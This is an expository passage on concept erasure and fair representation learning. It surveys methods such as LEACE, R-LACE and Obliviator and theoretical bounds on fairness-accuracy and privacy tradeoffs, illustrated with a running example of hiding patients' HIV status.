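Erasing a concept that a model needs damages its predictions much more. The LEACE paper reports an experiment, called concept scrubbing, that erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. The edits were fitted in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes what later layers receive. The loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also guards against linear predictors, but makes larger edits, raised the loss to 3.24 bits, which is worse than the 2.90 bits from predicting each token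 by its frequency alone.

### A product that linear extractors miss

This guarantee can leave out a lot, as the earlier example of two random numbers whose product is +1 exactly when the patient has HIV shows. Patients with HIV have the vector (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the others have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the average for each group is (0, 0). Computer scientists call this pattern exclusive or (XOR).

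The classes already have the same mean, so LEACE subtracts nothing and the hospital releases the vectors unchanged. An extractor that multiplies the two numbers in each vector still identifies the class correctly every time.

The linear threshold "HIV if Z₁ + Z₂ is greater than 1" classifies three of the four vectors correctly. Its true positive rate is 1/2 and its false positive rate is 0, so its advantage is 1/2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. An extractor that trains in the usual way, by minimising logarithmic loss, would end up with zero weights and miss the rule.

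One remedy is to add products of features to the feature list before erasing. Kernel methods do this implicitly by applying a linear predictor to a long or infinite list of functions of Z. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies the R-LACE game to such transformed features. In the example, the expanded vector is (Z₁, Z₂, Z₁Z₂), whose third entry differs between the two groups. Erasure turns it into (Z₁, Z₂, 0), which no linear predictor can use to distinguish the groups. But an extractor who receives this vector can recover the erased entry by multiplying the first two. More generally, *LEACE* notes that erasure fitted with one kernel tends not to protect well against others.

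### What later classifiers can recover

A company that receives a guarded representation will usually train its own classifier on it, and others may see only that classifier's predictions. In their work on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues ask whether those predictions can reveal the attribute. A log-linear model uses a softmax or logistic function to turn a linear predictor's scores into probabilities.

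They prove that if both the attribute and the company's prediction are binary, the prediction reveals no more than the guarded representation does. A linear rule followed by a second rule whose only input is the first rule's binary output is equivalent to a single linear rule, which the guarantee already covers. The proof requires the representation to be guarded against predictors that output one of just two fixed probabilities, and ordinary log-linear guardedness is not enough. In the XOR example, the rule "Z₁ + Z₂ is greater than 1" is a binary classifier whose outputs contain 0.31 bits of information about HIV.

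They also prove a version based on accuracy. If the attribute is balanced and no linear classifier predicts it with accuracy ε or more above chance, then any binary linear classifier's rate of positive predictions differs between the two groups by at most 2ε. The XOR rule reaches this limit, since its accuracy is 0.25 above chance and its rates of positive predictions differ by 0.5.

The protection fails when the later classifier has more than two classes. Suppose the company assigns patients to four categories, one for each vector in the XOR example. Each category's score is a linear function of Z, but picking the highest score is not linear. Anyone who sees the category knows the vector and can determine the patient's HIV status from it. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists whenever linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of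 the attribute.

In a test on BERT representations of biographies, with R-LACE used to erase gender, binary profession classifiers leaked little about gender, but it was possible to construct classifiers with four to eight classes whose predictions revealed it almost perfectly. Those classifiers were trained to leak gender, so the result shows what a malicious company could do and doesn't measure how much an ordinary profession classifier reveals.

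Even after erasure, a classifier that isn't trained to recover gender can still treat men and women differently. In the LEACE experiment, erasure reduced the typical gap between men and women in a profession classifier's true positive rate from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, its accuracy rose slightly to 78.1 percent, but the gap widened again to 0.158.

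### Solving for the task as well

*On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) solves a game that uses the task label Y, unlike R-LACE and LEACE. The encoder is linear, and so are the task predictor and the extractor, which both minimise squared error. The learner minimises (1 − λ)J_Y − λJ_A, where J_Y and J_A are the lowest losses that the task predictor and the extractor can achieve on Z.

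This objective is neither convex nor differentiable, but its global minimum has a closed form. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the solution depends on the matrix

B = λC_XA C_XAᵀ − (1 − λ)C_XY C_XYᵀ,

where C_XA and C_XY are the inputs' covariances with the attribute and the label. For any direction v of length 1, vᵀBv is the weighted benefit to the extractor of keeping that direction minus the weighted benefit to the task. The best encoder keeps the eigenvectors of B with negative eigenvalues and drops the rest, which also determines how long Z should be.

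The method gives exact endpoints for the tradeoff curve. Suppose Y and A have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and both are linear functions of the inputs. If only the task loss matters, the learner can release Y itself, which gives a task loss of 0 and an extractor loss of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the release must give a linear extractor no information about A, so that the extractor's loss is 1, the learner can release the part of Y that is uncorrelated with A, which gives a task loss of 0.36. Varying λ gives the points in between.

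Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti extend the solution to encoders that are linear in kernel features, but the theorem still covers only extractors that are linear in Z. They tested it on census records, hiding gender while predicting whether a person's income exceeded a threshold. The encoder reduced 14 features to a single number. A fresh extractor with two layers of 64 units predicted gender no better than always guessing the larger group, even though the theorem doesn't cover extractors of that kind. Accuracy on income was 84.1 percent, compared with 85.0 percent from the raw data.

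*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2021) enlarges the extractor's class instead. Its simulated extractor is a kernel ridge regressor, a kernel method with a penalty on large weights. A formula gives this extractor's best response to any encoder, so the learner can train a deep encoder by ordinary gradient descent, without the cycles that disrupt gradient-reversal training. However, the deep encoder makes the learner's problem non-convex, so training finds only a local optimum.

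One experiment used photographs of celebrities. The task was to detect high cheekbones without revealing whether the person was smiling, and these two attributes have a correlation of 0.45. The method gave a better and more consistent tradeoff between detecting one and hiding the other than alternating gradient training did. When the task was to detect smiling while hiding gender, which have a correlation of only 0.02, all the methods hid gender without hurting performance on the task.

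### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try to protect against nonlinear extractors in general. Their method, Obliviator, deals with the weakness in the (Z₁, Z₂, 0) example by letting the extractor transform the representation after the learner has edited it. If e is the learner's encoder, the game is

min_e max_{f,g} Cov(f(e(X)), g(A)),

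where f and g are smooth functions from chosen kernel families. A large covariance means that some function of the edited representation is informative about the attribute.

For a fixed encoder, the best f and g have a closed form. Obliviator uses a related measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances of the best pair and of all further pairs that capture different patterns. For suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only if Z and A are independent, in which case no extractor could learn anything about A from Z.

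Minimising this measure alone would allow the encoder to discard everything, so Obliviator also rewards it for keeping useful information. It works in rounds, each with two steps:

1. A small neural network learns to turn the round's input Zᵢ into a new representation Z. It minimises (1/n²) tr[K_Z H(K_A − τ₀K₀ − τᵢKᵢ − τ_Y K_Y)H]. Each K is a table of similarities between all pairs of the n examples, and H subtracts averages. The first term penalises dependence on the attribute, and the others reward dependence on the original representation, the round's input and the task label. If there are no task labels, the last term drops out.
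2. An eigenvalue problem finds functions of Z that covary strongly with the same three useful sources but have no covariance with any smooth function of A. The values of the best functions become the input for the next round.

The second step has an exact solution, but the first is a non-convex problem that the network solves only approximately. The rounds help because the next network is less likely to lose useful information that is easy to see. When Akbari and colleagues instead trained a single network with one or four hidden layers, erasure stalled before it was complete.

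They measured leakage with ten fresh extractors and reported the highest accuracy. Three were neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, started from different random weights. The other seven were support vector machines (classifiers that separate groups by a wide margin) with Gaussian kernels and various settings. A separate check with a five-hidden-layer network and several random forests detected no more leakage than the original ten.

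Testing several kinds of extractor mattered because, on the output of the single four-layer encoder, neural networks did no better than chance while one of the support vector machines was right about 80 percent of the time. After the eigenvalue step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The encoder's output had therefore contained the information, but the neural networks had failed to learn to use it.

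Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with INLP and four nonlinear methods on the biographies and two collections of tweets. Only Obliviator reduced the extractors' accuracy to about that of always guessing the larger group. The best earlier methods left it 12 to 14 percentage points higher with BERT representations fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points higher with the original representations and no task labels. Obliviator also had higher task accuracy than the other methods at every level of leakage.

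How much erasure reduced task accuracy depended on how closely the attribute and the task were related. In one experiment, the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones while hiding the writer's race, as inferred from dialect. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets in African-American English from 50 to 80 percent and lowered the share of sad tweets to match. Obliviator ran without the sentiment labels. The table shows sentiment accuracy, in percent, as erasure proceeds.

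| Extractor's accuracy on race | 50% of happy tweets | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75 percent | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65 percent | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55 percent | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

With no skew, reducing the extractor's accuracy to 55 percent lowered task accuracy by less than one point. With the strongest skew, it lowered task accuracy by 14.6 points, mostly after the extractor had fallen to 75 percent. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the skewed sample, which makes the estimate of dependence less accurate. But sentiment also predicts race in the skewed sample, so even a perfect eraser would have to lose some task accuracy.

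The last few points of leakage also took the most computation to remove. For biographies represented with the original BERT, full erasure without task labels took about eight minutes on one GPU, and two-thirds of that time was spent lowering the extractor's accuracy from 60 percent to the base rate. With fine-tuned representations, erasure took 73 minutes, nearly all of it after accuracy had fallen below 63 percent.

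Obliviator preserved more accuracy on profession with representations from the newer language models LLaMA and DeepSeek than with those from BERT. When it had access to the task labels, it fully erased gender from DeepSeek's representations with only a mild loss of accuracy. A large loss of accuracy with one model therefore doesn't prove that the attribute and the task are inseparable.

Obliviator has no counterpart to LEACE's theorem. Zero HSIC would prove independence, but Akbari and colleagues estimate it from a finite sample and approximate the kernels, and their optimization may stop at a local optimum. They describe a closed-form guarantee for nonlinear erasure as an open problem. The evidence that Obliviator works is that a varied set of extractors failed to recover the erased information.

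### An extractor that leaves the class

The learner chooses which class of predictors the guarantee covers, but the extractor moves second and can use a method outside that class. After R-LACE had removed gender information that linear predictors could use from GloVe vectors, a support vector machine and a network with one hidden layer, neither of which needs special equipment, still identified gender more than 90 percent of the time.

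But real extractors are also limited by their access and resources. If the hospital keeps the vectors and passes them only to a fixed linear classifier with a yes-or-no output, only that classifier reads Z, and a guarantee against linear rules covers it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise using linearly erased vectors only with linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. The results on multiclass predictions show that even this advice must be applied with care.

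A lack of data can also limit an extractor. Someone who knows the HIV status of only 50 patients may be unable to train much more than a linear predictor, whereas an insurer with a million records could train a large network. The hospital usually can't tell which of them will obtain its vectors.

Limits on computing power justify a much larger class, all efficient programs without the secret key. The masked HIV bit described earlier is safe against this class if the pseudorandom function is secure. But that bit is protected by encryption, and erasing an attribute from an ordinary representation is harder. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can do this against general nonlinear extractors without destroying useful information, unless the learner knows in detail how the data arose. One reason is that the representation might contain the attribute in an encrypted form that the learner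 couldn't find and remove. An extractor without the key couldn't read it either, so this failure would do no harm until someone obtained the key.

A guarantee against a limited class of extractors is useful when the hospital controls what reads the vectors or can justify an assumption about the extractor's resources. Once the hospital sends the vectors to an outside company, it doesn't control the company's software or budget, so a guarantee against linear predictors offers little protection.

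## What it costs to hide one named attribute

Even if the hospital could hide HIV status from every possible extractor, doing so could make the representation less useful. If patients with HIV return to the hospital more often than others, a representation that contains no information about HIV must also leave out some information about readmission. Several theorems give a lower bound on this loss.

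### Different base rates

Suppose the base rate of readmission is 80 percent for patients with HIV and 20 percent for other patients. A classifier whose predictions are independent of HIV status has to predict readmission equally often in both groups. If it predicts readmission for half the patients in each group, it must be wrong about at least 30 percent of the patients with HIV, because 80 percent of them are readmitted, and at least 30 percent of the others, because only 20 percent of them are.

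Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general version. Let p₁ and p₀ be the base rates, q₁ and q₀ the rates at which the classifier predicts readmission, and e₁ and e₀ its error rates. Within a group, q can differ from p only if the classifier makes mistakes, so |p − q| is at most e. By the triangle inequality,

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ |p₁ − q₁| + |q₁ − q₀| + |q₀ − p₀| ≤ e₁ + |q₁ − q₀| + e₀.

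Rearranging gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₁ − p₀| − |q₁ − q₀|.

The last term is the parity gap. If the predictions are independent of the attribute, the gap is zero and the error rates in the example sum to at least 0.6, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.3 or more. A nonzero gap lowers the bound on the sum by the size of the gap.

No better bound is possible from the base rates alone. If the files determine who will return, the hospital can start with perfect predictions and flip just enough of them to predict return at the same rate in both groups, anywhere between 20 and 80 percent. The two groups' error rates then sum to exactly 60 percent, but the chosen rate determines how the errors are split between the groups. At 20 percent, the classifier makes no mistakes about patients without HIV and is wrong about 60 percent of those with it. If only 1 percent of patients have HIV, its overall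 error rate is 0.6 percent, despite the high error rate for patients with HIV.

Zhao and Gordon's 2022 version of the paper gives an algorithm that turns the best unconstrained classifiers into an optimal randomised classifier with no parity gap. For attributes with more than two values, the bound has no simple formula, but a linear program computes it.

### Two bounds for the same leakage

No classifier built from Z can have a parity gap larger than α, the advantage of an unlimited extractor. If the two groups' base rates differ by Δ, the classifier's error rates on those groups therefore sum to at least Δ − α.

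Zhao and colleagues prove another bound, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence D. This measures how far two distributions are from their average, on a scale from 0 to 1 bit. For base rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each group's own entropy is 0.722 bits, so D is the difference, 0.278. Its square root, d = 0.527, is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Their theorem says that if α is at most D, then

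e₀ + e₁ ≥ ½(d − √α)².

The two bounds give very different numbers for the example:

| Extractor's advantage | Δ − α | ½(d − √α)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | No bound |

Both bounds are correct, but the second is looser because its proof converts error rates and the advantage into Jensen–Shannon distances by taking square roots, and small numbers have relatively large square roots. In the second bound, an advantage of 0.1 subtracts 0.316 from a distance of 0.527, more than half of it. In the first, it subtracts only 0.1 from a base-rate difference of 0.6. Since D is never larger than Δ, the second bound is always at most half the first. A learner with a binary task and a binary attribute therefore has no reason to prefer the second bound, and a value of 0.02 from it doesn't show that the attribute can be hidden with little error.

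### Equal base rates

When the base rates are equal, both bounds are zero. If the files also determine the outcome, the hospital can hide the attribute without losing accuracy, because it can release the correct prediction. Otherwise, hiding the attribute can still reduce accuracy.

Suppose half the patients in each group are readmitted. Based on their files, one in six patients with HIV will certainly be readmitted, and each of the rest has a 40 percent chance. Among patients without HIV, one in six certainly won't be readmitted, and each of the rest has a 60 percent chance. The most accurate classifier predicts readmission for one-sixth of the first group and five-sixths of the second, so its predictions reveal a lot about who has HIV. Its error rates for the two groups sum to 0.67. To predict readmission at the same rate in both groups, it has to change its predictions for some patients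 with a 40 or 60 percent chance. Each change makes an error 20 percentage points more likely for that patient, raising the sum to 0.80.

*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) gives the exact minimum error for cases like this. The error depends on how far the groups' distributions of predicted probabilities have to move to reach a common distribution of predictions. If the inputs determine the outcome, the error depends only on the groups' base rates.

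### The privacy funnel

The hospital may not know what others will use the representation for, so it may want to keep as much information about each file as it can. The privacy funnel is the tradeoff curve for this problem. For each amount of information u that the learner wants to keep, it gives the smallest possible leakage,

ε(u) = min I(A; Z) subject to I(X; Z) ≥ u,

where the learner can choose any randomised rule for computing Z from the file X. If the task is known, I(Y; Z) replaces I(X; Z). Razeghi and colleagues include the funnel in a larger family of problems that also limit how complex Z may be. They justify measuring leakage by mutual information partly on the ground that reducing it also limits what an extractor can gain under any bounded scoring rule.

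The exact curve is usually hard to compute, but *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses bounds that Flavio Calmon and colleagues published in 2017:

max(0, u − H(X|A)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A; X)/H(X).

The lower bound holds because I(X; Z) = I(A; Z) + I(X; Z|A), and the second term can't exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty left about the file once A is known. The learner can reach the upper bound by publishing the whole file with probability u/H(X) and a blank otherwise. Suppose there are four equally likely files, two of which belong to patients with HIV. Then H(X) is 2 bits and H(X|A) is 1 bit. A representation with no leakage can keep at most 1 bit about the file. One that keeps 1.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits, and the learner can always limit the leakage to 0.75 bits.

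Sometimes a representation with no leakage can't be useful. If the file is a single bit that is correlated with HIV, any Z that depends on the file is also correlated with HIV. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, state a linear algebra condition for when a useful representation exists. Roughly, it must be possible to change the mix of files so that the number of patients who return changes but the number who have HIV doesn't. This is easier when there are many possible files and the attribute has few values. A linear program then finds the most useful representation, unless the learner also limits how much information Z may contain about X. For that harder case, Zhong and colleagues give an algorithm and prove that it converges, though not necessarily to the global optimum.

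### Erasing a concept completely

*Fundamental Limits* also examines when a learner can keep the full H(X|A) bits without leaking anything about A to any extractor. It assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and that each occurs in only one group, so the original input always reveals A. The inputs within each group must then have the same list of probabilities, apart from the order, which is a strict condition. The erasure function pairs each input in one group with an equally common input in the other and gives both the same value of Z. Z then has the same distribution in both groups, so it reveals nothing about A. Someone who already knows a patient's group can still work out that patient's input from Z.

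The readmission example meets this condition if each file records only HIV status and readmission. Among patients with HIV, 80 percent return, and among the others, 80 percent don't. The erasure function assigns one value of Z to patients with HIV who return and patients without HIV who don't, and the other value to everyone else. Z then keeps 0.72 bits about the file, the most possible without leaking HIV status. Even so, every classifier that uses only Z has error rates that sum to 1, which is no better than always making the same prediction, whereas a learner that aimed to predict readmission could reduce the sum to 0.6. An extractor that learned elsewhere whether the patient had returned could also deduce the patient's HIV status from Z.

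If the groups have different lists of probabilities, *Fundamental Limits* maps each group at random onto a shared distribution, chosen with the mapping to keep as much information in Z as possible. Finding the best mapping is NP-hard, but a fast method comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum for each pair of distributions. The limit of H(X|A) is unreachable in this case only if the erasure function can't randomise or has too few output values, though the paper describes it as unreachable whenever the lists differ.

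The two groups do not need matching lists of input probabilities to reach the limit. For example, suppose one group has two inputs with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the other has two inputs with probability 0.5 each. Let Z take three values. In the first group, the common input gets the first value with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8, and the rare input gets the third. In the second group, one input gets the first value, and the other gets the second with probability 3/5 and the third with probability 2/5. The three values then have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in both groups, and Z and the group together still identify the input.

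In experiments on artificial data with known probabilities, the erasure functions removed the attribute and reached the limit when the groups' distributions matched. LEACE and INLP, which guard only against linear extractors, kept a lot of information but leaked the attribute. Two earlier nonlinear methods hid the attribute but lost much other information. The researchers also erased gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from an OpenAI model's representations of online comments. Their method leaked less than the others and kept about as much information as the nonlinear ones. But it had to estimate the probabilities from samples, which is hard for vectors with 3,072 numbers, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply here.

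In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) avoid estimating these probabilities. They train an encoder to produce Z and a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and the attribute A, and they penalize statistical dependence between Z and A. Because the decoder receives A separately, Z doesn't need to contain it. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of A, Z keeps exactly H(X|A) bits. The proof assumes that A and some independent hidden factor together determine X. In simulations, small violations of this assumption reduced performance only slightly.

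On BERT representations of biographies, their method reduced gender accuracy to about 56 percent, which they treat as roughly chance, and kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent. At the same level of leakage, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61 percent with profession labels and 56 percent without them. Much of the profession accuracy lost with Obliviator was therefore due to the method, not the data. The theorem doesn't guarantee the new results either, because training only approximates its two conditions.

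### Measured tradeoffs

Zhao and Gordon tested their bound on Adult, a set of US census records from 1994. The task was to hide gender while predicting whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earned that much, so the base rates differed by 0.197. Zhao and Gordon trained networks with different weights on an adversary's loss. The last column of the table is 0.197 minus each network's parity gap.

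| Weight on hiding gender | Overall error | Sum of group error rates | Parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Raising the weight from zero to 5 removed 83 percent of the parity gap and increased the overall error by less than one percentage point. The network already made enough mistakes to satisfy the bound, which didn't require many more. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 increased the error by another 3.5 points but barely reduced the gap. The bound rose by only 0.004 in that step, so it doesn't explain the extra error, which more likely came from overly strong adversarial training.

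Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods on Adult and on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs. On UTKFace, the task was to classify gender while hiding age or ethnicity. No method was best at both hiding the attribute and preserving accuracy. Adding differentially private noise either left the attribute exposed or severely reduced accuracy on the task, while adversarial methods gave better tradeoffs. These comparisons rank the methods but don't show how close the best ones came to the true tradeoff curve.

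Later researchers tried to estimate the curve itself. In *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) distinguish two curves. The label-space curve is the best possible tradeoff if Z can depend directly on Y and A, so it depends only on how those two are related, while the data-space curve is the best possible if the learner has to compute Z from X. Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate each curve by training a network many times, varying the weight given to fairness and using a closed-form solution for the last layer.

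The experiments used photographs of celebrities and US census records. Under equalised odds, which lets Z reveal as much about A as Y does, the label-space curve was almost flat at 100 percent accuracy, because a perfect classifier meets that standard. The data-space curve was about 20 percentage points lower when the constraint was loose and about 40 points lower when it was strict. Most of the lost accuracy in these cases came from the limits of the data, not from the relation between Y and A, so better data could reduce the loss.

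On another dataset, FairFace, the task was to classify a person's sex while hiding race. There was no visible tradeoff between accuracy and parity. A perfect classifier would have had a parity gap of only about 3 points, so the difference in base rates forced almost no errors. A standard adversarial method was 92.5 percent accurate with a gap of 6.1 points, while the new method was 94.4 percent accurate with a gap of 3.1.

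Dehdashtian and colleagues also evaluated more than 1,000 pretrained image models. Most were far from the estimated data-space curves, but a few did better than the curve on FairFace, probably because their developers had trained them on more data. The estimated curves could be too pessimistic, because the network may not find the best solution, or too optimistic, because the researchers fitted and evaluated the network on the same samples.

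The problem is simpler if the hospital releases only a yes-or-no prediction, because the parity gap is then exactly the extractor's advantage. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use the fact that the best classifier under a limit on the gap applies a separate threshold to each group. Without a limit, it predicts readmission when the probability is at least 1/2. To shrink the gap, it raises the threshold to 1/2 + λ/(2π₁) in the group with more positive predictions and lowers it to 1/2 − λ/(2π₀) in the other, where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population. Varying λ traces the curve, and the calculation needs only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome, so there is no network to train.

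On Adult and on images that many people had labelled, this curve showed less error at each parity gap than almost all the competing methods. The exception was the method in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024), which often gave an even lower curve. Kozdoba and colleagues say their method computes the optimal curve for representations, but Sharma and colleagues argue that it optimises a substitute objective and can overstate the remaining gap. Sharma and colleagues have the stronger case when the probabilities are accurate, because they start from the form of the optimal classifier. On Adult, though, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, and any errors in that model carry over to the curve.

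Small samples add another source of error. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) find that limited data affects the groups unequally, and they work out how best to divide a sample between the groups.

Removing a concept from an image generator involves a similar tradeoff. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that the damage to neighbouring concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L, where κ measures how entangled the concepts are, ε is zero for perfect erasure and L is a constant. Results from thirteen unlearning methods were consistent with this lower bound.

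### Biased labels

Some researchers object that this cost may exist only because the labels are biased. In the theorems, any disagreement with the recorded label is an error, even if the label is wrong. Suppose half the patients in each group need follow-up care, but biased records show a need for 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. A classifier that classified every patient correctly would disagree with the records for at least 30 percent of patients in each group, so its measured error rates would sum to at least 0.6, as the bound requires.

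The objection is right about cases like this one, so a developer should check how the labels arose before treating the bound as a real loss. But the loss is real when the groups do differ. If patients with HIV return more often, even a perfect record of readmissions will show different base rates, and hiding HIV will force errors. Correcting biased records could also reveal a larger difference than the originals showed.

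*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), which studies property tax assessments, cites work that improved fairness and accuracy together by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data. These results are compatible with the bound because a model well short of the tradeoff curve can improve in both respects, and more informative data can move the data-space curve. Fairness in that literature also usually means small differences in error rates, which doesn't require predictions to be independent of the attribute.

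### Equal error rates

Accuracy parity requires the two groups to have the same error rate. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) presents it as an alternative to demographic parity, because a perfect classifier satisfies it even when the base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon show that hiding the attribute can help to achieve it. For a classifier that uses Z,

|e₁ − e₀| ≤ n₁ + n₀ + α + m.

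Here n₁ and n₀ are the error rates of the best possible classifier for each group, α is the unlimited extractor's advantage, and m measures how often those two classifiers disagree. If Z nearly determines the outcome and the same rule works for both groups, reducing α forces the error rates closer together.

However, hiding the attribute can increase the other terms. In the example where Z showed only whether readmission matched HIV status, α, n₁ and n₀ are all zero. But the best rule for patients with HIV is the opposite of the best rule for the others, so m is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A classifier could be right about every patient in one group and wrong about every patient in the other.

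The evidence from the Adult dataset is weak. The difference between men's and women's error rates was 0.115 without adversarial training and between 0.106 and 0.116 with it, even though the parity gap fell by as much as 85 percent. Zhao and Gordon attribute the small change to noise in the data and to differences between the best classifiers for men and women.

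## When the extractor chooses the target or brings outside knowledge

The bounds on hiding HIV status assume that the hospital knows what to hide, whose files it will encode and what the extractor already knows. But an extractor that moves second can pick another target, and the hospital doesn't control which patients a company later studies or what an outsider already knows. Three impossibility results show what a learner can't guarantee when these assumptions fail.

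### Least privilege

Security engineers try to give every program and user only the access needed for the job, a rule they call least privilege. Several machine-learning researchers proposed the same rule for representations, so that Z would contain only what the task requires. Stadler and colleagues were the first to define this idea formally, and they proved that it has limits.

Some leakage comes from the task itself. A company that accurately predicts whether patients will be readmitted also learns about any attribute correlated with readmission. If half the patients have HIV, and 80 percent of them return compared with 20 percent of the others, anyone who knows the outcome can guess HIV status with 80 percent accuracy. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of the task, defined as the best possible accuracy when guessing an attribute S from the task label Y alone. This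 leakage can be hard to foresee. In one collection of face photographs, attractiveness labels were correlated with gender labels, so a system that rated attractiveness also gave away some information about gender.

The simplest definition of least privilege would forbid Z from making any attribute other than Y easier to guess. That is too strict, because "readmitted within 31 days" is a different attribute from "readmitted within 30 days", and anything that predicts one predicts the other. The conditional principle allows for fundamental leakage by giving the extractor the true label. A representation satisfies it with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

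Pr(the best guess of S from Z and Y is right) / Pr(the best guess of S from Y is right) ≤ 2^γ.

S can be any fact connected to Z only through the file and the outcome. The logarithm of the largest such ratio is the conditional version of maximal leakage.

### The theorem and a worked case

The theorem's main premise is that every label has some chance of being correct for every possible input. Under that premise, γ is at least the usefulness of the representation Z, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of its accuracy at predicting Y to the base rate. If a task has two equally likely labels and Z allows 90 percent accuracy, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so some attribute becomes at least 1.8 times easier to guess, even for an extractor that already knows the label.

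The proof starts from the fact that Y is connected to Z only through the input X, so Z can't be more useful for predicting Y than its maximal leakage about X allows. That leakage depends only on which inputs are possible. If every input can have every label, learning the label doesn't rule out any inputs, so the conditional leakage is as large as the unconditional leakage.

Suppose the files of 20 patients record only whether each patient's risk is high or low, and Z includes this information. Nine of the ten high-risk patients are readmitted, as is one of the ten low-risk patients. Predicting readmission from Z is then right 90 percent of the time.

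An extractor knows that a certain patient returned and wants to know which of the 20 it is. Ten patients returned, so without Z its chance of guessing correctly is at best 1/10. If Z shows a high risk, nine candidates remain, and if Z shows a low risk, only one does. The extractor's average success is therefore 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, twice its success without Z. It can identify the patient who returned despite a low risk with certainty, but its chance of identifying each of the other nine rises only from 1/10 to 1/9.

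### How much depends on the premises

Stadler and colleagues show that when every label is possible for every input, only a representation unrelated to the input achieves γ = 0. The result changes if the file determines the label. For example, if the task is to report whether a file records a penicillin allergy, the hospital can release only the answer, which is perfectly useful and leaks nothing beyond the label.

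Stadler and colleagues consider their premise realistic because labels are often noisy or subjective, but even a tiny amount of noise satisfies it. Suppose there are two million patients, half of whom return, and the recorded risk is misleading for only one patient in each half. An extractor that knows the outcome can identify a patient two times in a million instead of once. The ratio is still 2, although almost nobody's privacy has changed. The ratio can therefore be large even when the risk to most people is very small.

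The definition also lets S depend on both the file and the outcome, as a patient's identity does in the example with 20 patients. If S could depend only on the file and independent chance, Z would make S at most 1.11 times easier to guess. The outcome already reveals the risk level with 90 percent accuracy, so an extractor without Z could succeed at least 90 percent as often as the best extractor with Z.

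The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not that a harmful one does. Identity clearly matters, but the attribute that leaks most may be an arbitrary subdivision of patients that nobody would want to know about. Stadler and colleagues suggest that a narrower class of attributes, such as those an extractor can identify efficiently, might allow a better tradeoff, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

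They also prove that local differential privacy implies least privilege with the same parameter, and conclude that least privilege can't preserve more usefulness. This conclusion is too strong, because two standards can have the same upper limit on usefulness but differ in how much they allow in a particular case. With a permitted factor of 1.8, a rule that releases a noisy copy of a balanced input bit can report the truth 90 percent of the time under least privilege, but only 64 percent of the time under local differential privacy. In exchange for this accuracy, the learner gives up protection against rare but revealing outputs.

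### Censoring one attribute at a time

Stadler and colleagues tested whether ordinary attributes leak in practice, which the theorem doesn't settle. They used about 13,000 face photographs labeled for 12 attributes, such as smiling, pale skin and heavy makeup. In each test, a network learned to predict one attribute. An extractor with a fifth of the photographs then tried to infer another attribute from the network's last layer and the true task label. For every task, the representation's leakage about at least one other attribute exceeded its usefulness for the task, with both measured as log ratios.

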